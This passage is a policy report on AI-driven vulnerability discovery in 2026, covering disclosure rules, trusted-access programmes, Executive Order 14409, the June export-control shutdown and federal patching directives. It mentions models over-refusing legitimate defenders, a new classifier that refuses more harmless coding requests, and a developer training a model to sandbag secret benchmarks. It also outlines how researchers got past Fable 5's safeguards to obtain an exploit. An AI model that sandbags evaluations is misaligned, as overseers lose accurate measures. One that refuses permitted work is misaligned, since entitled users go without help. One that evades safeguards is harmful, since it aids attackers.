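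Human checking has also become less thorough. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that contractors validated every report before Anthropic sent it, and they promised to announce any change. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without this check. Anthropic discloses this on the dashboard and notes that some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The others, who already have too much to do, now have to screen out false alarms themselves, which paid reviewers did before.

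### Disclosure rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the company's disclosure deadlines for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will aim to publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, or when a patch is released, if sooner. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details. It also promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports.

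OpenAI has no fixed deadline for publishing a flaw. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review every report and normally leaves publication until the software's maker agrees. OpenAI may publish without agreement if attackers are exploiting the flaw or the maker does not respond, and it may tell CISA or a similar body. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, gives makers 90 days to produce a fix and users usually another 30 days to install it before publishing the details. Since 2025 the team has also publicly named the affected product about a week after reporting a flaw.

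The case for shorter deadlines is that keeping a flaw secret protects users only until someone else finds it, and AI makes that more likely. Garrity found that 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger already had patches when Anthropic reported them, so others were evidently finding the same flaws. But shorter deadlines are risky because maintainers have often missed even the 90-day deadline. If they work no faster in 2027, Anthropic will either publish many flaws that attackers can still use or grant so many exceptions that the deadline has little effect. OpenAI's policy avoids that problem, but under it a slow software maker can leave its customers unaware of a flaw for a long time.

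### OpenAI's trusted access programme

Anthropic chose a few dozen organisations, whereas OpenAI let defenders apply. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme opened in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited scheme for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Approved users faced fewer refusals, but OpenAI still prohibited data theft, malware and unauthorised testing.

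OpenAI widened the programme in steps. In May it previewed a specialised model in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). From June, vetted security companies could build its trusted-access model into products for their customers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A business with no security researchers could then benefit without applying. In August, OpenAI announced two tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), and the more permissive one came with a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI used that model to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and reported them privately to Google, which issued a fix.

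Such programmes exist because a defender and a criminal may type the same request. A company that wants to know whether a flaw in its server is dangerous may need a working exploit to find out, so a model that refuses everyone blocks defenders too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. Checking identities gives an AI company more information than the wording of a request does, but it doesn't reveal whether an approved user has permission to test a particular system, or whether a thief has taken over the account. The company needs to monitor use to detect those problems, so OpenAI may limit access to its most permissive models for customers who don't let it retain their data. Defenders who accept its terms may have to let OpenAI keep a record of the weaknesses in their own systems.

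### The argument over who goes first

The best evidence for restricted access comes from companies that fixed their own products. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's earlier model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Giving one browser maker early access can protect everyone who uses its browser. Criminals did not have the model while this work was under way.

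The head start was short, however. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many competitors to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI announced in August that its unreleased model Astra had reached critical hacking ability. The patch counts show that a few months were much more useful to Mozilla, which has paid engineers and can release its own updates, than to volunteer maintainers.

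Critics can also object that a private company decided whose systems to protect. Anthropic said in June that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Rationing a scarce tool by that measure is sensible, but a regional hospital or a small water company would rarely qualify. Small operators do benefit when the makers of their software fix it, but this doesn't help with software they wrote themselves, or with the forgotten keys and careless settings that attackers exploited in the autumn. Small operators also couldn't learn from the partners' discoveries until May, when Anthropic first allowed partners to share findings outside the programme, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

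Most organisations abroad also had to wait. The June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and noted that Anthropic would not name the newcomers. The Financial Times listed countries friendly to the United States, including France, India and Japan, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. It also reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). If so, ENISA may have waited two months for a tool that American banks and software companies already had.

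A public body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, though an agency like the NSA might prefer to keep some flaws for spying. Anthropic suggested at launch that an independent organisation might eventually take over such work. Until then, the company both chooses the partners and publishes the figures by which others judge the project. Schneier considered its "trust us" attitude a big problem. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws in September, but Garrity found that the company's ledger listed only 202 as fixed, which gives Schneier's concern some support.

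### Government steps in

Mythos led the Trump administration to speed up its work on AI security policy, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and other officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April. Officials also pressed for more federal agencies to get the model, even though the Pentagon had moved in March to drop Anthropic from military work over limits the company wanted in its contracts. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release.

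Anthropic wrote that same day that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of such a model. A week later, it released one to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had changed its position. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests they flag as dangerous. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

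On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately verify users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including the defenders. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the government's action as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The trigger was a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and produce a demonstration exploit for one. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including competitors', could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of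 the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt notice of serious bypasses. It asked for binding rules that would apply equally to all leading developers. It had reason to want them, since an immediate order had shut down its newest products for more than two weeks, with no agreed standard for how serious a bypass had to be to justify such an order.

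Anthropic widened access again in August, when it brought Mythos 5's security capabilities to more defenders through partner companies and offered $35 million in credits for open-source security work, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October it began accepting open applications, much as OpenAI had done from the start. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the first, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Professional attack-testing teams can apply for the second. The third is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank networks, and Anthropic reviews every application for it with the US government.

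## Testing before release under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department made Anthropic take down its two newest models. The order, which grew out of official alarm about Mythos, sets out how the government should examine such models before release. It makes the examination voluntary, but the main dispute is whether a company can refuse in practice.

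### Section 3, clause by clause

The order's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build the system in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department. Section 2 separately covers federal networks and a clearinghouse for software flaws.

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process (benchmarks are standard tasks with scores) for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", at their own discretion.

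A developer could check for itself whether it had passed the computing threshold in President Biden's order. Trump's threshold is closer to what officials worry about, but a developer can't check its own model against a classified test.

Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. It can also work with officials to select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. Anthropic had picked Glasswing's launch partners without such a procedure.

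The 30 days were a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump withdrew that draft, and his stated concerns included the long review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. The only other notable change BGR found was that the final order added the Commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult.

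Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. But the clause doesn't remove any power an agency already has under a statute, and section 5 expressly preserves such powers.

In section 4, Trump told the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. An executive order cannot create a crime, so the section only changes what prosecutors work on first. It doesn't settle what happens to a developer whose model breaks into someone else's system without being told to.

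Government testing before release predates the order. In May the Commerce Department had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. The order added a secret threshold and a leading role for an intelligence agency, and it gave the government a say in who gets a model first.

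### One model on its way to release

An American company training a model that has become very good at finding software flaws may ask the NSA whether the model is covered, but the order doesn't specify when to ask. The model may improve after an early assessment, but waiting may force the company to postpone a planned launch. The order also has no rule on whether an updated version needs a new assessment.

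After running its tests, the NSA has no deadline for an answer and no duty to give reasons, and the order provides no procedure for a company to contest the result. Even if the director decides that the model is covered, the company has no legal duty to hand it over.

It does so anyway, on 1 March. The order leaves open whether the government receives a copy of the weights or only logs in to the company's servers. The difference matters because spies could steal the government's copy. The order also doesn't state what officials should look for during the 30 days. The terms of access must include limits on use, but the public text doesn't specify whether the NSA may use the model to find flaws for its own spying.

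If officials find an alarming problem on 20 March, the order gives them no power to delay the release and no procedure for asking the company to fix it. If they find nothing, the company can give trusted partners access on 31 March. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30-day review ends with release to partners, not with public release as press accounts often said, and that the order sets no limit on how long the partners' early access lasts.

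The order doesn't define a trusted partner or specify whose choice prevails if the company and officials disagree. For example, the company might want to include a German maker of hospital software, while officials prefer an American power company. Just Security notes that the law firm A&O Shearman advised businesses to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of being selected.

The order does not include general release as a step, so on paper the company could publish the model on any day, even the day before the government's access was due to begin. It would probably consider what happened to Anthropic before doing so.

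### The legal basis of the June shutdown

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

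Lutnick used the export-control rules rather than Executive Order 14409. These rules let the department send a company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

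Both fit poorly. The regulation concerns certain users in certain countries, whereas the ban covered foreigners regardless of who they were or where they came from. The harder problem is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

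Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds little support for treating that exchange as a release of technology. The department wrote in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Advisory opinions it published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 also exclude remote use of cloud software from export controls, and all three were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

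The government could reply in two ways. It could point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, so that access gradually leaks the technology. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat sharing the program with a foreigner as a deemed export. The government could also argue that a model's answers might themselves be controlled "technology" if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. That could justify controls on certain answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

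Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favorable to the government and called the legal framework plausible on its face. He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and he too doubted that remote use was an export. The ban on foreign employees handling the weights has the strongest legal basis, though it could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

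### What set it off, and how it ended

The two sides agree that the Amazon researchers' bypass led to the letter, but they disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that turned up a few minor, already known flaws. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government.

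Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who gave Axios a broader reason for the restriction, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were hardened. If that was the real concern, repairing Fable 5's safeguards could not have resolved it. Anthropic's later tests support its account of the bypass, although the company was not a neutral judge. Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad after the Pentagon dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restriction.

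The government and Britain's AISI had also worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic had therefore done much of what the order invites developers to do, but it still lost both products three days after release.

Lutnick relaxed the ban on 26 June, exempting selected organisations using Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but kept the controls on Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the models. On 30 June he wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic restored general access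 to Fable 5 on 1 July.

Outsiders tried to find out how the department had reached its decision. On 18 June, members of Congress asked for its evaluation method and every legal authority it had relied on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the measure and that the law required no such review (S&P Global, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, leaving the court little time to rule.

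Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of any option milder than a shutdown. Anthropic has proposed a partial remedy, a scale for scoring bypasses that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could discover the bypass. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models produced the same results. It might score higher on the third, because the request was simple. A shared scale would at least have given the two sides specific criteria to debate in June.

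### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick relaxed the Mythos ban, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was limiting the launch at the government's request. OpenAI described the limited launch as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users.

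OpenAI rated Sol, the strongest of the models, below its "critical" level of hacking ability. In tests on the browser projects Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by AI chips) on automated attempts to break the models' safeguards. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office still had concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

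Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the preview. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the participants' names with officials, but the technology news site The Information reported, according to TechSpot, that the administration would approve customers case by case. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

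No published legal order required this delay. The framework that would govern such releases did not exist yet, so OpenAI and the officials improvised, and a rival preparing its own launch could learn little from the result.

### The framework that nobody outside may read

Officials finished the framework around the order's deadline at the start of August, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) confirmed on August 3. The next day, White House staff went through it with invited companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to The Next Web. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. The companies had to rely largely on memory because officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text.

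The public therefore knows about the contents only through unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the fullest account, adds a few details missing from the order. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form, which makes an assessment less likely to go out of date. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

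The framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Axios' sources could not tell which trusted partners would get early access, or whether foreign governments could be among them. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in September, added that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release.

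The definition also differs from the order's, which sets a threshold for cyber capability and uses a classified test to determine whether it is met. "National security risks" could also include help with biological weapons, for example. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have widened the scheme or the sources summarised it loosely.

The secrecy affects companies unequally. Firms with less advanced models seemed likely to fall outside the framework, and firms not invited to the meetings did not know what it contained. Critics cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A small developer whose model suddenly improves would have to enter a process that its largest competitors helped write.

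The text was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News released *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

### Licensing in all but name

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case against the system. In his argument, a de facto licence is permission that no law requires but that a company dare not go without.

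The argument begins with the government's leverage. A single Commerce Department letter that formally limited only foreigners took two products off the market worldwide within hours. The government is also a large customer, and the Pentagon had already shown in its dispute with Anthropic that it would punish a supplier. Officials have this leverage even if they don't mention it when they ask for a delay.

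Companies have done as officials asked. Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release openly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* says that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that stay out risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations.

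The last part of the argument is that a company has no practical way to appeal. Section 5 of the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer can't show that officials misapplied a threshold it has never seen. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger must show a more basic fault, such as that the department had no power to act. Even a company with a good case may prefer to negotiate, because its new model could be out of date before a judge rules.

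Clause (c) of the order disclaims licensing, no company has to submit a model, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. An ordinary licensing system makes it an offence to operate without a licence, whereas a company could ignore this framework and release its model without violating it.

Just Security adds that the president could not have created a mandatory system alone, because the order cites no statute and courts would quickly block a mandate without one. This is a good reason to think that officials cannot formally refuse a release under section 3, but it gives less assurance that they cannot pressure developers. The government removed Fable 5 under a different statute, on doubtful authority, and no court had stopped it by the time it chose to relent.

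The companies' cooperation does not prove that they were coerced. Just Security argues that leading companies have their own reasons to take part, because a place in the trusted circle gives them standing and helps keep out competitors. On the day of the order, OpenAI published its own proposals for governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would press for mandatory evaluations. Anthropic objected to the June letter but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Conner himself accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos, and he wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and access to the courts. Much of the dispute is therefore about rules and appeals, and less about whether the government should ever stop a release.

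It is reasonable to keep the tests secret. Detailed offensive benchmarks could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. A developer that knew the tasks could also train its model to do badly on them and score below the threshold. But these reasons apply only to the benchmarks. Publishing the definition of a trusted partner, the NSA's deadline for a decision or the name of an official who hears complaints would not help attackers. The order calls for classified benchmarking and does not require officials to withhold the rest. A critic in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* says that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so the people who build the models may not be able to learn how the government judges them.

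"Voluntary" accurately describes the decision to submit a model, but it is a much less accurate description of the decision to launch one after officials have objected. But there is still little evidence of a settled licensing system. It comes mainly from two cases in a single month, both before officials had finished the framework and before the companies made their further pledges in September. The critics' case would be much weaker if a developer launched a product over an official objection and kept it on the market.

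### Open models

Officials left open models out of the framework. According to Axios' sources, it states that nothing in it should be read as restricting such models after release. This is partly a practical choice, because a Chinese developer has little reason to give the NSA a month's access to its next model, and American officials cannot recall files that people have already copied.

One objection to reviewing closed models is that it misses open ones that can do similar things. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Fable 5's results in the Amazon report, finding the same flaws and writing the same demonstration attack. The June ban did not affect that model. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 also support the objection, because the model refused none of the exploit-writing tasks.

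The exclusion looks hardest to defend for American developers that release weights. Anthropic could take Fable 5 down within hours and restore it with a better filter. The developer of an open model can't do this after release, and users can strip out the safeguards, so testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability. Yet the framework reportedly reserves its 30 days for closed models. Including American open models would slow them down while foreign competitors released theirs freely, but a voluntary review would let each developer decide whether to accept the delay.

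Reviewing only closed models can still be useful if they are ahead of open ones. Officials learn what a new model can do before models with similar abilities can be downloaded, and trusted partners get time to patch. The benefit depends on how long the lead lasts and whether defenders use that time. CAISI can test open models after their release, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then attackers can download them too.

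Heavy pressure on closed models may also shorten the lead by sending customers elsewhere. An article in Lawfare reports that the June ban damaged trust among users abroad. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models to "control their fate". Advertising is weak evidence of what customers did. But a foreign bank that lost Fable 5 overnight has a practical reason to keep a downloadable model in reserve, and no review under section 3 would have examined that model.

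## The Gold Eagle clearinghouse and federal patching orders

Early access to a powerful AI model helps defenders only if someone fixes the flaws they find with it. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 covers access. Section 2 covers fixes, and President Trump gave agencies 30 days to do nearly everything in it.

### What section 2 ordered

The order, published in the Federal Register, starts with the government's own networks. Trump told the Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems to prioritise defending those networks. He told CISA to issue binding operational directives for civilian agencies, expand programmes that provide AI-enabled defensive tools, and help other organisations get such tools. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which would rarely have qualified for Glasswing, and lets CISA help them obtain covered frontier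 models "where appropriate".

Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. A clearinghouse is a central body that receives reports of flaws, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to people who can fix the flaws. This one was also supposed to look for flaws itself, keep different teams from scanning the same code, and help distribute patches.

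AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily, and the order does not let the Treasury make a software company fix its product. Trump also provided no new money. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and described it as using the "existing authorities and resources of the federal government".

### The route of a report

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with contributions from CISA and the Pentagon, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Gold Eagle's technology belongs to the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. SEI hosts the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a secure website where people who find flaws can talk to the companies that must fix them. CISA sponsors VINCE, and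 analysts at SEI's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) handle its cases. Gold Eagle works inside VINCE, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, although some launch reports described a new platform.

Suppose a regional bank scans its payment software with an AI model and finds what looks like a serious flaw in an open-source library that thousands of other companies use. The bank could write directly to the library's maintainers, as most finders will probably continue to do, or it could report the flaw to the government through VINCE. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows the bank to stay anonymous by using an account that doesn't identify it.

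An SEI spokesman told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before CERT/CC receives them. According to CISA's fact sheet of 14 August, Gold Eagle also validates reports and removes duplicates. Duplicates can be hard to identify because two models may describe the same flaw differently. For example, one report might name the function that crashes, while the other names the function that passed it bad data.

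Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), a set of slides from April, describes CISA's process before Gold Eagle. An analyst checks whether the flaw is already public, searches old cases and opens a new one if nothing matches. The analyst then connects the finder with the software's maker and asks the maker to confirm the flaw. A government laboratory can assess the technical impact if necessary.

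The library's maintainers now need to write a patch. A senior White House official said at the launch that a team of industry and government engineers was working to "triage, prioritize, and fix" flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The official didn't say how many engineers were on the team or whether they would write patches for volunteer maintainers. Writing patches could be their most useful work, since thousands of the flaws Anthropic reported to maintainers still had no known fix in November.

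Finally, the flaw becomes public and everyone who uses the library has to install the patch. Operators of critical systems would benefit from a warning before publication, but each additional recipient could leak the details to an attacker. In July, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to distribute this information safely.

The public lists of flaws continue alongside Gold Eagle. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a list that the non-profit MITRE runs for the government, gives each publicly known flaw an identifying number. CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities is much shorter and covers only flaws that attackers have used. The flaw in the bank's library would normally get a CVE number by the time it became public, and CISA would add it to the catalogue only if somebody exploited it. If the bank also found an intruder, it would have to report the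 intrusion through the existing incident channels.

### Patching deadlines for federal agencies

CISA responded to Trump's request for binding directives by issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, eight days after he signed the order (CISA, 2026). The directive sets deadlines for 16 combinations of risk factors, so CISA had probably started drafting it before the order. But Chris Butera, who presented it for CISA, described its purpose in almost the same words as the order. CISA appears to have issued no further directive in response. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate* describes a directive from earlier in the year, on network equipment that manufacturers no longer update.

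Under the previous rule, from 2021, agencies generally had 14 days to fix a newly listed flaw in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and six months for an older one. The deadlines were the same for a public website and an internal print server. The new directive requires agencies to determine, for each flaw, whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control. CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every flaw with a CVE number, so agencies only have to work out the first.

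Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) gives the fullest account of the resulting deadlines, though Tenable sells vulnerability management software and so has an interest in agencies finding the job difficult.

| Time allowed | Flaws covered |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | In the catalogue and gives total control |
| 3 days | Certain other dangerous combinations, such as a flaw on a publicly exposed system that attackers can automate and that gives total control |
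| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalogue, and several high-risk combinations outside it |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as a flaw on an internal system that attackers can automate but that gives only partial control |
| Next system upgrade | Flaws with none of the four risk factors |

If an agency runs the bank's open-source library on its public website, and the flaw lets an automated attack take total control, the agency has three days to patch, even if nobody has exploited the flaw yet. If CISA then adds the flaw to the catalogue, the agency must also check whether anyone broke in before it installed the patch. It must patch its internal servers within three days too, because the deadline is the same for internal and public systems once attackers are exploiting a flaw that gives total control. In less serious cases, the agency can get more time by taking the system off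 the public internet.

These are calendar days, so a deadline can fall on a Sunday. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) calls the timelines unusually aggressive, and shorter than those of most companies with mature security programmes. According to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, Butera thought agencies could meet them despite severe cuts to staff and budgets, and said this was why CISA had not chosen 24 hours. CISA's main evidence is that only 1 percent of flaws needed a fix within three days, while more than 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. But Tenable notes that these figures came from an initial analysis at one large agency. An agency with more public websites could have a much larger share of urgent work.

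The change is sensible if an agency can't patch everything, and few organisations can. Tenable cites a Verizon report which found that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and took a median of 43 days. However, an agency that judges each flaw separately and defers the low-ranked ones may leave in place the kind of chain that the FBI warned about in December. Many of the weaknesses in the autumn attacks were misconfigurations or forgotten keys, which don't normally have CVE numbers and so have no deadline under the directive.

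*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that the guidance also does not address flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are already using but CISA has not yet catalogued. AI may make both more common, because models find flaws faster than maintainers fix them.

### Who has to comply

The directive covers federal civilian agencies, but not national security systems or certain systems belonging to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It also affects some private companies, because CISA told agencies to review their contracts with firms that run systems for them, so that the contractors meet the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules mandatory by 7 December. A cloud company that sells to the government often runs the same software for all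 its customers, so it may have to patch faster for all of them.

Federal law requires agencies to comply with binding directives, but CISA can do little to an agency that doesn't. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that more than 75 percent of civilian agencies had missed the deadline in an earlier directive on cloud security, and blamed CISA's lack of power to compel them. The 2021 directive had the same weakness. It made agencies report their progress but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

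CISA gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new timelines in full, so they have no compliance record yet. They got some practice in October, when CISA ordered them to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites. The flaws could let attackers take over government web servers without a password. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the order two days before the deadline. It was not clear how many attacks had succeeded.

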